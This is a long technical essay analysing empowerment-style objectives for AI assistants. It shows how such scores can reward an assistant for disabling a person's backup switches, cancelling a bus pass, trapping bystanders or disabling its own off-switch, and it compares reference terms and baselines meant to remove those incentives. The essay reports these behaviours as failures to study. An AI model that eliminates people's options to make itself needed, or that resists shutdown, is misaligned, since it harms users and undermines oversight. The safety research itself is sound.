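The program that generates grids places boxes where they can trap the user and checks that the bystander can reach their goal, so the user usually has something to gain and the bystander something to lose.

Assistants trained to increase the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of the generated grids, depending on what the assistant could do. Assistants that inferred the user's goal and worked towards it disempowered the bystander in 49% to 96%. Replacing an empowerment score with a goal-based one would therefore not by itself protect other people.

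In one grid, the assistant frees the user by pushing a box into a hallway, which shuts the bystander in. Yang and colleagues note that the user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside. In another grid, the assistant can freeze the bystander for four steps. It did this more often as training went on, although its only reward was the user's empowerment.

The bystander might be someone the user relies on. In their conference abstract *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) mention that caregivers and family members are often present where assistive technology is used. If the person shut in the hallway is the user's caregiver, the user loses a human helper while the assistant's score goes up.

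The score could not have reflected that loss, because of how Yang and colleagues estimate it. For each possible first action, they simulate many runs in which everyone acts at random from then on, and record where the user ends up. The estimate is how much information the first action gives about the user's final position, assuming all first actions are equally likely. Since the caregiver acts at random, a call for help does not change what they do, and they can only get in the user's way. The assistant acts at random too, so its obedience to the user does not raise the estimate. And because only the user's position counts, a lamp switch or a telephone adds nothing to the estimate unless it changes where the user can go.

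Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They generated 110 versions of one grid by moving the key and the goal, and the original assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and had no significant effect on it in the rest, but the user's reward was significantly lower. Adding a caregiver to the score would give an assistant a reason to leave the caregiver free to move, but it wouldn't give the assistant a reason to preserve a bus pass or a set of switches, which have no empowerment of their own.

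### Experiments on the assistant's own user

Disempower-Grid does not test whether an assistant removes its own user's spare options. A limited search found no experiment that does, though one may exist. The published evidence therefore supports the claim that these scores can lead assistants to obstruct people, but the specific prediction about spare options is based on arithmetic.

The closest result for an assistant's own user comes from Franzmeyer and colleagues. In one of their grids, the leader wants an apple at the end of a dead-end path. The path is open, so the assistant only has to keep out of the way. When the horizon was one step and the reward gave enough weight to the future, the assistant stood in the entrance and kept the leader out. At longer horizons with the same weight, it stayed away. With Du and colleagues' method, the assistant in this grid left the path clear at horizons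 of one and two steps but blocked it at every longer horizon tested, up to twelve.

The blocked path was the leader's only way to the apple. The assistant was adding up the leader's scores across all the states the leader visited, and it blocked the path because the leader would have scored low in the dead end, where few moves are available. Capacity can fail in the same way. Suppose a person in a hall has eight possible outcomes, or 3 bits, and is about to step into a cupboard where they have only two, or 1 bit. The total over the two steps is 4 bits. Locking the cupboard leaves seven outcomes in the hall, or 2.81 bits, but the person now stays there for both steps, so the total rises to 5.61 bits. Removing an option never raises capacity in any single state, but it can raise the sum over the states a person actually visits.

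A direct test would be easy to build from Du and colleagues' doors. The robot would control doors B, C and D, which would all start open, and it could close any of them without penalty. A robot trained on the variance of end states should close either C or D. One trained on the number of reachable rooms should have no preference between closing one of them and leaving both open.

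## Scores based on reaching goals, and the case for fewer options

Every score so far measures how much a person can change, whether or not they would want the changes. That is how a robot could prefer a board of seven useless toggles to doors leading where the person wants to go. Individual power starts from goals instead. For each goal a person might have, Heitzig and Potham ask how likely the person would be to reach it if they tried, and they combine the answers into one number:

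individual power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over all possible goals g.

C(g) is the chance of reaching goal g, reduced a little for each step of delay, and ζ (zeta) is a number above 1. If the robot enables the doors, the person is certain to reach whichever of the four goals they choose, and the score is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If it enables the toggles, every chance is 0 and the score is minus infinity, so the robot enables the doors. In the lamp room, with the eight arrangements as goals and a perfect assistant, individual power is 3 bits, the same as capacity.

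(The figures for lamps, scenes, menus and journeys below are worked here from the published formula.)

### Why the formula has this shape

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from seven axioms. One of the two that matter most for a person's alternatives is neutrality between goals, which means the score depends only on how reachable the goals are, not on which goals they are. Losing the only way to reach a hospital therefore counts the same as losing the only way to dim a lamp, if both ways were equally reliable.

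The other axiom is a preference for reliability. If a person becomes slightly worse at reaching an unlikely goal and better by the same amount at reaching a likelier one, the score must rise. This requires the exponent ζ to be greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham (2025) illustrate the axiom in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* by comparing a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. With ζ = 2, the certain outcomes give 1² + 1² = 2, or 1 bit. The tosses have four possible results between them, each of which the person can reach with probability ½ at best, so they give 4 × (½)² = 1, or 0 bits. Capacity is 1 bit in both cases.

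They recommend ζ = 2 partly for its symmetry. If the lamps are set at random whatever the person does, each of the eight goals has a 1/8 chance of being reached and the score is −3 bits, compared with +3 bits for full control.

None of the axioms refers to how a person reaches a goal. Turning on a lamp with a switch and having the assistant turn it on fulfil the same goal, unless the list of goals distinguishes between them.

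### A second route for a person who makes no mistakes

A perfectly rational person always takes the best route available. If the assistant grants every request, the person can already reach each arrangement with probability 1, and the switches cannot raise it. Individual power is 3 bits with or without the switches, so removing them doesn't change the score, just as it doesn't change plain capacity.

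A second route raises the score if the person can try it after the first one fails. Suppose the assistant fails 1% of the time. Without the wall switches, the person has a 0.99 chance of reaching each goal, and the score is log₂(8 × 0.99²) = 2.97 bits. With them, the person sees that the lamps have not changed and uses the switches, which brings the score back to 3 bits if we ignore the delay. The switches therefore add about 0.03 bits.

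Capacity gave nearly the same value only because this example happens to have eight arrangements. In individual power, the backup is worth ζ × log₂(1/0.99) bits, however many goals there are. With a million outcomes, a visible 1% failure rate reduces capacity by 0.2 bits but individual power by only 0.03 bits. A higher ζ protects the backup more, since doubling this exponent doubles the backup's value. The backup is also worth more when the assistant is less reliable, reaching 0.30 bits at a failure rate of 10%. All of this requires the assistant to include its own failures in the calculation, as Heitzig and Potham suggest in their appendix.

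Adding goals to the list can protect the switches more strongly. Suppose the list contains the eight arrangements plus the same eight "set without the assistant". A rational person with switches can reach all sixteen goals, which gives a score of 4 bits. Removing the switches leaves eight reachable goals and lowers the score to 3 bits. An assistant could not make up that loss by accepting typed requests, although it could when the score counted sequences of states.

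But the score then depends heavily on who writes the list. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list can distort the score, because some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest making every state in the robot's model of the world a goal, but then the score depends on how the model defines its states. The switches, for example, count only if a state records how the lamps came on. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that individual power is a safe objective by itself, and they warn that a robot maximising this kind of score can game the choice of goals. An assistant with influence over the list could, for example, split the goals it serves into finer ones.

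### A second route for a person who errs

Individual power uses a model of how people behave, including their mistakes. The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, in which a person picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × its chance of reaching the goal). β (beta) measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose correctly. At β = 2, they are about 7.4 times as likely to press the right button as any one wrong button.

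Suppose an assistant offers four lighting scenes, each with its own button, and any of the scenes could be a person's goal. With β = 2, the person gets the scene they want with probability e²/(e² + 3), or 71%. With ζ = 2, individual power is log₂(4 × 0.711²) = 1.017 bits.

Suppose we add a wall switch that produces one of the scenes, total darkness. Someone who wants darkness now has two correct choices among five controls and succeeds 83% of the time. Someone who wants any other scene has one more wrong choice, so their chance of success falls from 71% to 65%. The three losses outweigh the one gain, and individual power drops to 0.966 bits. An assistant trained on this score would therefore gain about 0.05 bits by removing the switch.

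If every scene has a switch, the right answers and the wrong ones double together and nothing changes:

| Scenes that also have a switch | Individual power |
|---|---|
| None | 1.017 bits |
| One | 0.966 bits |
| Two | 0.964 bits |
| Three | 0.985 bits |
| All four | 1.017 bits |

The score penalises uneven duplication. A person with a full set of switches is fairly safe, since removing the first one lowers the score and removing all of them doesn't raise it. With a partial set, the assistant can reach 1.017 bits by either installing the missing switches or removing the existing ones, and removal is usually easier. People mostly have partial sets. For example, a bus serves some of the places a car does, and a neighbour can help with some of what an assistant does.

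The extra switch lowers the score even without the preference for reliability. When ζ = 1, a value that removes this preference and that the axioms rule out, the switch lowers the score from 1.51 bits to 1.47. If the model of the person is right, removing the switch helps them, because it raises their average chance of success over the four scenes from 69% to 71%.

### How far the penalty depends on the model of error

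Heitzig and Potham also use a second model, called ε-greedy, in which a person chooses at random on a fraction ε (epsilon) of occasions and otherwise makes the best choice. If ε is 20% and there are four buttons, the person has an 85% chance of getting whichever scene they aim for. The extra switch raises this to 88% for darkness and lowers it to 84% for the other scenes, so the average stays at 85%. Because the score rewards reliability, the uneven chances raise individual power very slightly, from 1.5311 to 1.5317 bits. Under this model, the same score therefore gives the assistant a small reason to keep the switch.

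Even with a Boltzmann-rational model of the person, the score penalises the switch only if the person is reasonably competent. With four scenes and ζ = 2, the score rewards the switch when β falls below about 1.04, the point at which the person gets the scene they want just under half the time. The penalty also shrinks as the person becomes very accurate, to only 0.007 bits at β = 5.

Researchers who infer people's aims from their behaviour know that Boltzmann rationality handles similar options badly. *LESS is More* (2020) attributes errors in such inferences to similar selections and proposes a model that accounts for similarity. If the darkness button and the darkness switch shared the weight of a single option, every chance would be 71% and the score would be 1.017 bits, with or without the switch. But this model needs a designer to specify in advance which features make options similar.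 If those features include whether the person speaks or uses their hands, the button and the switch count as different, and the penalty returns.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions another alternative, random-utility models, in which people choose the best option according to values that vary at random. Here too, the result depends on the model's details. A second control for the same scene makes a difference only if the values vary separately for each control rather than for each scene. The paper adds that no kind of noise can account for all the ways people fail to act optimally.

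Whether individual power rewards removing a partial backup depends on an assumption about human error that nobody has tested for backups. A designer who chose Boltzmann rationality because it is standard would unintentionally create an incentive to remove the backup.

### The best length for a menu

Heitzig and Potham see an advantage in modelling error, which is that their robot will not overwhelm people. A robot maximising capacity would offer as many options as it could. Theirs would stop when additional options caused too many mistakes. If each option leads to a different goal, they show that the best number is about

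(e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1).

At β = 2 and ζ = 2 this is 6.4, so the robot would offer six options.

A duplicate button lowers individual power well before the menu becomes too long. With four scenes on offer, adding a fifth button for a new scene raises individual power from 1.017 to 1.074 bits, while adding a fifth button for one of the existing scenes lowers it to 0.966.

Longer menus raise a different problem. Suppose a person might have any of 24 goals, and the robot decides how many of them to offer:

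| Options offered | Chance of reaching a goal on the menu | Individual power | Average chance over all 24 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 7% |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 15% |
| 12 | 40% | 0.95 bits | 20% |
| 24 | 24% | 0.50 bits | 24% |

Cutting the menu from 24 options to six more than doubles individual power. It also helps anyone whose goal is among the six, who now succeeds 60% of the time. But the other eighteen goals are out of reach, and a person equally likely to have any of the 24 goals succeeds less often than before. The score rises because of the preference for reliability. At ζ = 1, longer menus always score higher, so the formula sets no upper limit on their length.

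Neutrality makes this worse, because the score does not depend on which six options remain. An assistant could keep six ways of playing music and remove the telephone.

The same effect can make the score reward cancelling a person's bus pass. In the earlier example of the car and the bus, cancelling the pass lowers a rational person's individual power from 3.32 bits to 3, just as it lowers capacity, so the score favours keeping the pass. For a person with β = 2, who chooses among thirteen actions (seven car trips, five bus trips and staying at home), cancelling it *raises* individual power from 1.00 to 1.08 bits. This happens even though two places become unreachable and the average chance of success over the ten outcomes falls from 44% to 41%.

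The recommended length is also very sensitive to β. The formula gives about two options at β = 1 and nineteen at β = 3. Under the ε-greedy model, there is no best length if the person chooses at random less than half the time.

### Do people do worse with more options?

The idea that too much choice harms people owes much to a 2000 study by Iyengar and Lepper, in which 12% of customers bought jam when a supermarket stall displayed six kinds, but only 2% did when it displayed 24. Later results were mixed. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants and found an average effect of virtually zero, with large differences between studies.

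*A Better Test of Choice Overload* (Dean, Ravindran and Stoye, 2022) argues that an average effect of zero may hide a real one. Most studies test for overload by checking whether people choose nothing more often when the menu is longer. But a longer menu is more likely to contain something they like, so they should choose nothing far less often. If 12% of customers buy from six jams, and liking one jam is independent of liking another, about 40% should buy from 24. If only 30% did, that would be a sign of overload, but the usual test would miss it because 30% is still more than 12%.

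Dean and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 1,832 people could keep $3.50 or take one of up to twelve amounts written out as sums. Using their test, they found strong evidence of overload that conventional methods would probably have missed. The overload began with just two alternatives, when people kept the $3.50 more often than expected from their choices with one alternative.

Long, Sun and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in *The Choice Overload Effect in Online Recommender Systems*. They varied the number of products recommended to 1.6 million online shoppers, and purchases rose and then fell as the number grew. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* reports that two products did best and three or four did worse, especially for expensive items.

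Other people do better with more options. *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions* found that people offered four or sixteen mental health exercises appeared more likely to do one than people offered a single exercise, and were more satisfied with their decision. I don't expect one number of options to suit shoppers, patients and people controlling their lights at home, and the evidence doesn't particularly support six.

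Most of these experiments also find people giving up on choosing, a possibility the robot's model leaves out. A person in the menu calculation always picks something, and sometimes picks wrongly. The experiments vary the number of different things on offer, so they provide little evidence about the effect of having a second way to get the same thing.

The closest evidence on near-duplicate options comes from medicine. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) gave 402 physicians written cases, including one about a patient asking for more of an opioid. The alternatives to the opioid were anti-inflammatory drugs with similar risks and benefits. When there was one alternative, 30.5% of physicians chose it over the opioid. When there were two, three or four, 55%, 59% and 55% chose one of them.

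If each drug had the same weight as the first, Boltzmann rationality would predict 47%, 57% and 64%. So similar options seem to draw choices towards their group, which is how the darkness switch causes harm in the model. But the share didn't rise further after two drugs, which fits better with what Altinger and colleagues suggest, that physicians may have sorted the drugs into groups. Fewer than 70 physicians saw each longer list, so the trial cannot show which account is right.

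### Hiding an option and destroying it

Even where a shorter list of options helps, the assistant can shorten it without eliminating anything, for example by putting the spare switch in a drawer. Recommending one option may be enough. In the theoretical model of *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025), people faced with many similar options give up because they do not know where to start, and a recommendation restores their incentive to look.

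Hiding options also has drawbacks. In *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) had people choose among 6 to 24 posters. In one of the two experiments, some sets were built around posters the participants had bookmarked beforehand. Participants chose from those sets faster, in 5.5 seconds on average instead of 6.3, but chose no better as the sets grew, apparently because they put in less effort. The experiments had only 17 and 28 participants. Still, people can usually get back an option they have hidden, unlike one that has been eliminated.

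Individual power may not reflect that difference. An example is the same four scenes with β = 2, ζ = 2 and one spare switch for darkness. When the assistant fails, a warning light comes on, and the spare switch, if the person has it, is the only control left.

| The spare switch | Assistant never fails | Assistant fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| On the wall | 0.966 bits | 0.950 bits |
| In a drawer the person can open | 1.017 bits | 0.998 bits |
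| Destroyed | 1.017 bits | 0.988 bits |

Hiding the switch and destroying it score the same if the model contains no failures, and hiding scores 0.01 bits higher once it does. But destroying the switch still scores higher than leaving it on the wall until the assistant fails about 4% of the time, so below that rate an assistant that could not hide the switch would have a reason to destroy it.

The 0.01 bits also depend on how the model is built. It has to include situations in which the visible controls stop working, extend far enough into the future to reach them, and treat opening the drawer as something the person can do. It also has to predict correctly that the person would remember the drawer. If they have forgotten it, the switch is no more useful to them than a destroyed one, and the score should be 0.988.

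Above all, the person must be able to bring the option back without the assistant. People reach many hidden options through a "show more" button or a spoken request. If the assistant controls that button, the spare switch is unavailable on the evenings when the person needs it. The true score is then 0.988 bits, the same as if the switch had been destroyed, even though the person could retrieve it on any other day.

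## Formulas that stop paying for elimination

A marginal-contribution score stops rewarding the assistant for removing the switches if the reference term stays the same whatever the assistant does. The term also has to be unaffected by everything the assistant did in the past and anything it led the person to do, such as giving up a bus pass.

The proof is short. Let T(π) be the person's average total empowerment when the assistant follows policy π. Let B be the average reference term, which by assumption is the same for every policy. Then for any two policies π and π′,

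score(π) − score(π′) = [T(π) − B] − [T(π′) − B] = T(π) − T(π′).

The score therefore ranks policies in the same order as total empowerment does, with the same margins between them. B can depend on chance events, such as a flood that ruins the switches, as long as the assistant's policy doesn't change their probabilities. Errors in B don't change the ranking either, because overstating B by one bit lowers every policy's score by one bit.

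The score again creates the same incentives as plain capacity, with the same faults. For example, it ranks seven useless toggles above four doors.

### Keeping or disabling the switches

Suppose the assistant either keeps the switches or disables them in the first step, and the designer scores it in the second. The assistant obeys every request. The designer could recompute the reference term from the current state of the room, record it before the first step, or take it from a simulated world where nobody deployed the assistant.

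| Reference term | Three lamps: keep | Three lamps: disable | Four lamps: keep | Four lamps: disable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed from the current state | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Recorded at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Simulated without the assistant | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

(The papers do not contain these figures or the later ones for lamps, which follow from the definitions.)

With either independent reference, disabling the switches does not raise the score in the three-lamp room and lowers it by one bit in the four-lamp room. Cancelling the bus pass now lowers the score from 0.74 to 0.42 bits instead of raising it to 3. An assistant that finds the switches already broken no longer lowers its score by repairing them, since the score is 3 bits either way.

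The recorded and simulated references differ when the world changes by itself. If damp would have ruined the switches before the second step, the recorded reference is 3 bits and the simulated one is 0. The simulated reference measures the assistant's contribution more fairly, but the same policy scores highest with either one.

Both ways of setting the reference can easily go wrong. If the assistant's maker records the reference again every January, an assistant that disables the switches in December scores 3 bits throughout the next year. Replacing the assistant with a new version and starting a new record has the same effect. A simulation needs a model of how the person would have lived without the assistant, and if that model learns from data gathered while the assistant is at work, it will reflect the assistant's actions.

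### Reference points from work on side effects

Researchers have compared reference points most closely in work on side effects, the damage an agent does on the way to its goal. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give an agent its task reward minus a constant times the distance between the current state and a baseline state. They consider three baselines:

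- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

Penalizing an agent when the starting state becomes unreachable leads it to interfere. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The starting state can't be reached once the customer eats the sushi, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt. An assistant with this penalty might stop a person from selling a car they no longer want.

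The inaction baseline avoids this, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it can lead an agent to undo its own good work. If an agent earns a reward for saving a vase that would otherwise have broken, the intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, so the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break.

Inaction can also mean either that the assistant is installed but does nothing, or that it was never installed. The two differ because a person may cancel a rival service on the day the assistant arrives, in which case they would still have that service only if the assistant had never been installed.

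*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline to stop agents from undoing their own work, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still builds on its method. The stepwise baseline handles slow effects poorly. In one of the 2019 paper's examples, an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The baseline compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step, which still leaves time to disable it on the next, so the penalty is only 1 unit. If the comparison were with an actual shutdown, the penalty would be 250 units at the paper's usual discount rate.

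Simulating several further steps of inaction fixes that example, but *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) describes a remaining problem. If an agent opens the front door to go to the store, the open door becomes part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to close it.

These results do not carry over directly to a marginal-contribution score. Under a penalty, the agent loses reward by moving away from the baseline, so it has a reason to stay close to it. A marginal-contribution score only subtracts a reference term, which does not create that incentive. The assistant therefore has no reason to block the sale of the car when the baseline is the starting state, or to break things it has repaired when the baseline is inaction. The stepwise baseline avoids both problems in a penalty, but in a marginal-contribution score it brings back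 the reward for elimination.

Say the designer scores the assistant after each of ten actions, the first of which disables the switches:

| Reference term | Total score if it keeps the switches | Total score if it disables them |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction since the start | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 27 |
| Current state | 0 | 30 |

On the first step, the stepwise reference is 3 bits, because the switches would still work if the assistant had done nothing. On each of the remaining nine steps, doing nothing leaves the switches disabled, so the reference is 0 and the assistant earns 3 bits.

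### Subtracting in the update or in the reward

Even a reference term that the assistant can change is harmless in one place. Many systems learn by policy gradients, which means that training makes each action more or less likely according to the return, the total reward that followed it. The adjustment after taking action a in state s is proportional to

(return − baseline) × ∇ log π(a | s),

where ∇ log π(a | s) is the change to the policy that makes a likelier. A baseline b(s) that depends on the state but not on the action has no effect on average, because

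Σ π(a | s) · b(s) · ∇ log π(a | s) = b(s) · ∇ Σ π(a | s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes the others less likely by the same total amount, and the adjustments cancel. Subtracting a baseline therefore leaves the objective unchanged, and researchers do it because a good baseline makes learning less noisy.

Let b(s) be the person's unassisted empowerment in the current state, and suppose the designer subtracts it as a baseline in the training update. When the assistant chooses whether to disable the switches, they still work, so the baseline is 3 bits for both choices and doesn't favor either. The baseline may be 0 at the next step, but there it affects only what the assistant learns about its next action. If the designer instead uses the difference as the reward, that 0 counts toward the return for the earlier action, and training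 makes disabling the switches more likely.

Ben-Gal and Tong give a general form of the condition for language models that answer in parallel. Given the prompt, the baseline's average must not depend on the model's own output. They also prove that an inaccurate baseline doesn't bias what the model learns, as long as it is estimated without that output.

### From difference rewards to teams of language models

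The difference utilities that inspired the marginal-contribution score have a condition that already covers repeated action. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) defines an agent's effect set as everything, at any time, that would change if the agent's initial state changed. The paper states a theorem that if the subtracted term holds the whole effect set at fixed values, a change to one agent raises that agent's utility if and only if it raises the utility of the whole system. The fixed values don't have to describe a possible world, so nobody needs to simulate what would have happened without the agent.

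In the lamp room, the effect set includes the switches. A designer following the theorem would subtract the empowerment of a room with working switches, whatever the assistant had done to the real ones. The marginal-contribution score holds only the assistant's present behaviour fixed and keeps the switches in the state the assistant left them.

Wolpert and colleagues tested a shortcut in a simulation where 168 agents each choose a night to visit a bar that is best when neither empty nor packed. An agent's choice has little lasting effect on the others, so they computed its difference reward by fixing only that choice. In one version of the problem, agents with this reward reached the best attendance five times as fast as agents that all shared one reward, and in another they were over thirty times as fast. The shortcut suits the bar because each week starts afresh, but it doesn't suit a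 house where the switches stay as the assistant left them.

Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, applied difference rewards to agents that act many times. At each step, an agent receives the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received if the agent had acted differently. If the alternative action is doing nothing and the reward is the person's empowerment, this is the marginal-contribution score, which gives the agent 3 bits at every step after the switches are gone.

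Castellini and colleagues instead subtract the average reward over the actions the agent might have taken under its own policy. They argue that this is an unbiased baseline, so the agents still learn to maximise the team's total reward. In their proof, they treat the sum of these averages over time as independent of the agent's action. The first term is independent, but later terms depend on later states, which the action can change.

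Each later difference compares an action with the agent's own average in the same state, so it averages to zero, and the agent learns, on average, only from each action's immediate effect. An assistant trained this way would gain nothing by disabling the switches, but it also wouldn't learn to avoid losing the fourth lamp if the loss came a step later. Castellini and colleagues report that their method can outperform others, particularly with many agents, so the error may matter little where immediate rewards are a good guide.

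The 2026 methods for teams of language models largely avoid this difficulty because each model acts once per task. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, train a Thinker, which writes out reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and answers. The Thinker's credit is the reward for the joint answer minus the reward when the Solver works alone. The Solver produces its solo answer without seeing the Thinker's text, so the Thinker cannot lower the subtracted reward by writing something unhelpful. Compared with a shared reward, this raised accuracy on 500 mathematics problems by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for four models under one training method. Results on other problem sets were mixed.

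Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, handle longer chains of agents. To calculate an agent's credit, they subtract the reward expected before it acts, given what earlier agents have done. They don't subtract the agent's effects on later agents, so an agent that makes its successors' work harder loses credit. They leave for later work tasks in which the state changes from step to step.

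Ben-Gal and Tong also analyse a signal that fails the condition. If training rewards only the model whose answer a router selects, each model learns to maximise its reward from being selected. The resulting bias equals the reward that the model takes from its competitors.

A household assistant acts thousands of times in the same rooms, so a reference term that doesn't depend on its current action can still depend on its past ones. Training can also have slow effects, since a Solver that always practises with a good Thinker might become worse at working alone. The method doesn't reward the Thinker for causing this, because each update treats the Solver as fixed, but it doesn't prevent it either. Li and colleagues mix solo results into the Solver's own reward, which should help.

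### Alternatives in a causal diagram

A designer can look for such routes before training a system by drawing a causal diagram. The diagrams in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) use arrows from causes to effects to connect an agent's decision, the things it affects and its utility. In one example, a recommender system chooses posts to get clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the opinions influence the clicks, so the system could get more clicks by making those opinions more predictable.

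They call this an instrumental control incentive. An agent has one over a variable when the agent's best achievable utility would change if that variable took the value a different decision would have given it, while the decision itself stayed the same. A diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility.

The marginal-contribution score has two paths through the switches:

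decision → switches → reference term → score

decision → switches → total empowerment → score

An independent reference term removes the upper path but not the lower one, which in the four-lamp room gives the assistant a reason to keep the switches.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) exclude from the score any effect an action has through a chosen part of the world. They intend this for "delicate" things, such as a person's political beliefs, where the best state is hard to specify and deliberate influence can easily do harm. A path-specific objective scores each action as if the delicate part had the value it would have had under some default action. The designer can estimate that value by simulating a trusted policy, by using a rule for how things normally change, or by freezing the present value. As with the reference term, the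 estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly.

The designer treats the person's alternatives as the delicate part and doing nothing as the default, then scores the assistant as if the switches still worked. In the four-lamp room, total empowerment and the reference term are then both 4 bits, even after the assistant has disabled the switches, so both choices score 0. Using an independent reference alone lowered the assistant's score by one bit for losing the fourth lamp, and the path-specific objective removes that penalty.

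Farquhar and colleagues test the idea on an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way unless the person is in the river for some other reason. Likewise, an assistant with such an objective would not disable the switches to make itself needed, but it would have no reason to repair them if they failed by themselves.

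Farquhar and colleagues also tested the path-specific objective on simulated users who grow more interested in whatever a recommender shows them. It slowed the change in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations altered preferences somewhat. They conclude that removing an incentive gives safety only if the delicate thing is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. A person's alternatives are often not stable, because keeping them available takes money, repairs and practice.

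### What an indifferent assistant lets go

In the three-lamp room, an assistant with an independent reference term scores 0 whether or not the switches work. If maintaining them carries any penalty, it scores higher by neglecting them. If the assistant visibly fails 1% of the time, working switches add 0.03 bits as a backup, so it maintains them only if the penalty is smaller than that. A path-specific objective doesn't count those 0.03 bits, because it is calculated as if the switches were there.

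Skills can disappear without anyone deciding to save on upkeep. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, simulate this with 100 people over 200 steps, repeating each setting 50 times. Every person has a skill level H and hands over a share D of their tasks to an AI system, both between 0 and 1. Skill changes according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The first term represents learning, at a rate set by α. Learning requires practice, so this term shrinks as people delegate more. Learning is also slow for people with little skill left, but the small number ε keeps relearning possible. The second term represents forgetting, at a rate set by β. People delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own skill and when people around them delegate. The AI in the model has no goals and takes nothing away from anyone.

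Park and colleagues chose forgetting rates to match earlier studies, including one in which 19 endoscopists' detection rate for precancerous growths fell by 21% after 12 weeks of working with AI. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95.

The steep fall around 0.85 comes from the form of the equations, and Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis. The model also assumes that disuse causes forgetting, so it cannot be evidence for that. It does show how people could lose most of a skill to a system that has no incentive to weaken them.

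Suppose setting the lamps by hand takes skill, and a person's skill declines to 0.16, meaning they get the arrangement they intend 16% of the time and a random one otherwise. Their unassisted empowerment falls from 3 bits to about 0.10, while a perfect assistant keeps their total at 3. The assistant's score stays at 0 if the reference term is independent, but rises from 0 to 2.90 bits if the term is recomputed.

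In the simulation, practice slows the loss of skill. At K = 0.90, requiring people to do 20% of tasks themselves raised their average skill from 0.16 to 0.31, and requiring 40% raised it to 0.53. More frequent AI failures also helped, because people had to do the work. But if an assistant in the lamp room openly declined one request in five and left the person to set the lamps with a skill of 0.31, the person's total empowerment would fall from 3 bits to about 2.5. The assistant's score would fall by the same half bit, so training would discourage it from giving the person any practice.

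## Formulas that penalise elimination

A fixed reference term removes the reward for disabling the switches in the three-lamp room, but it gives the assistant no reason to look after them. The assistant has such a reason only if its score rises with what the person could do without it. Designers can arrange this in at least four ways:

- A failure hedge averages the person's empowerment over a world where the assistant works and a world where it has stopped.
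- An unassisted-only score counts the control the person would have if the assistant did nothing, and ignores everything else.
- A floor lets the assistant maximise total empowerment as long as unassisted empowerment stays above a set level.
- A worst-loss score counts what the person would keep after losing whichever single channel matters most.

In the three-lamp room they give these scores, in bits. In the last column, the assistant has learned to dim the lamps, which adds eight arrangements that the switches cannot produce.

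| Score | Switches, obedient assistant | No switches, obedient assistant | Switches, assistant ignores requests | Switches, assistant also dims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure hedge, 1% weight | 3 | 2.97 | 3 | 3.99 |
| Unassisted only | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total, with a floor of 3 | 3 | Not allowed | 3 | 4 |
| Worst loss of one channel | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

(These figures, and the weights and thresholds below, are worked here unless the text credits a source.)

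### Planning for the assistant to fail

Heitzig and Potham describe the failure hedge in an appendix. The designer wraps the robot's learned world model in another model that adds a fixed chance, at every step, that the robot goes out of action temporarily or permanently. While out of action, the robot passes on every turn. The designer sets this chance, so a long run without breakdowns does not lower it.

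Let w be the weight on the failed world, T the person's empowerment while the assistant works and A their unassisted empowerment. Then

score = (1 − w) × T + w × A.

If w is 1%, losing the switches lowers the score by 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 bits. A backup adds the same amount to plain capacity when the assistant fails 1% of the time, but here the designer can set w higher than the true failure rate.

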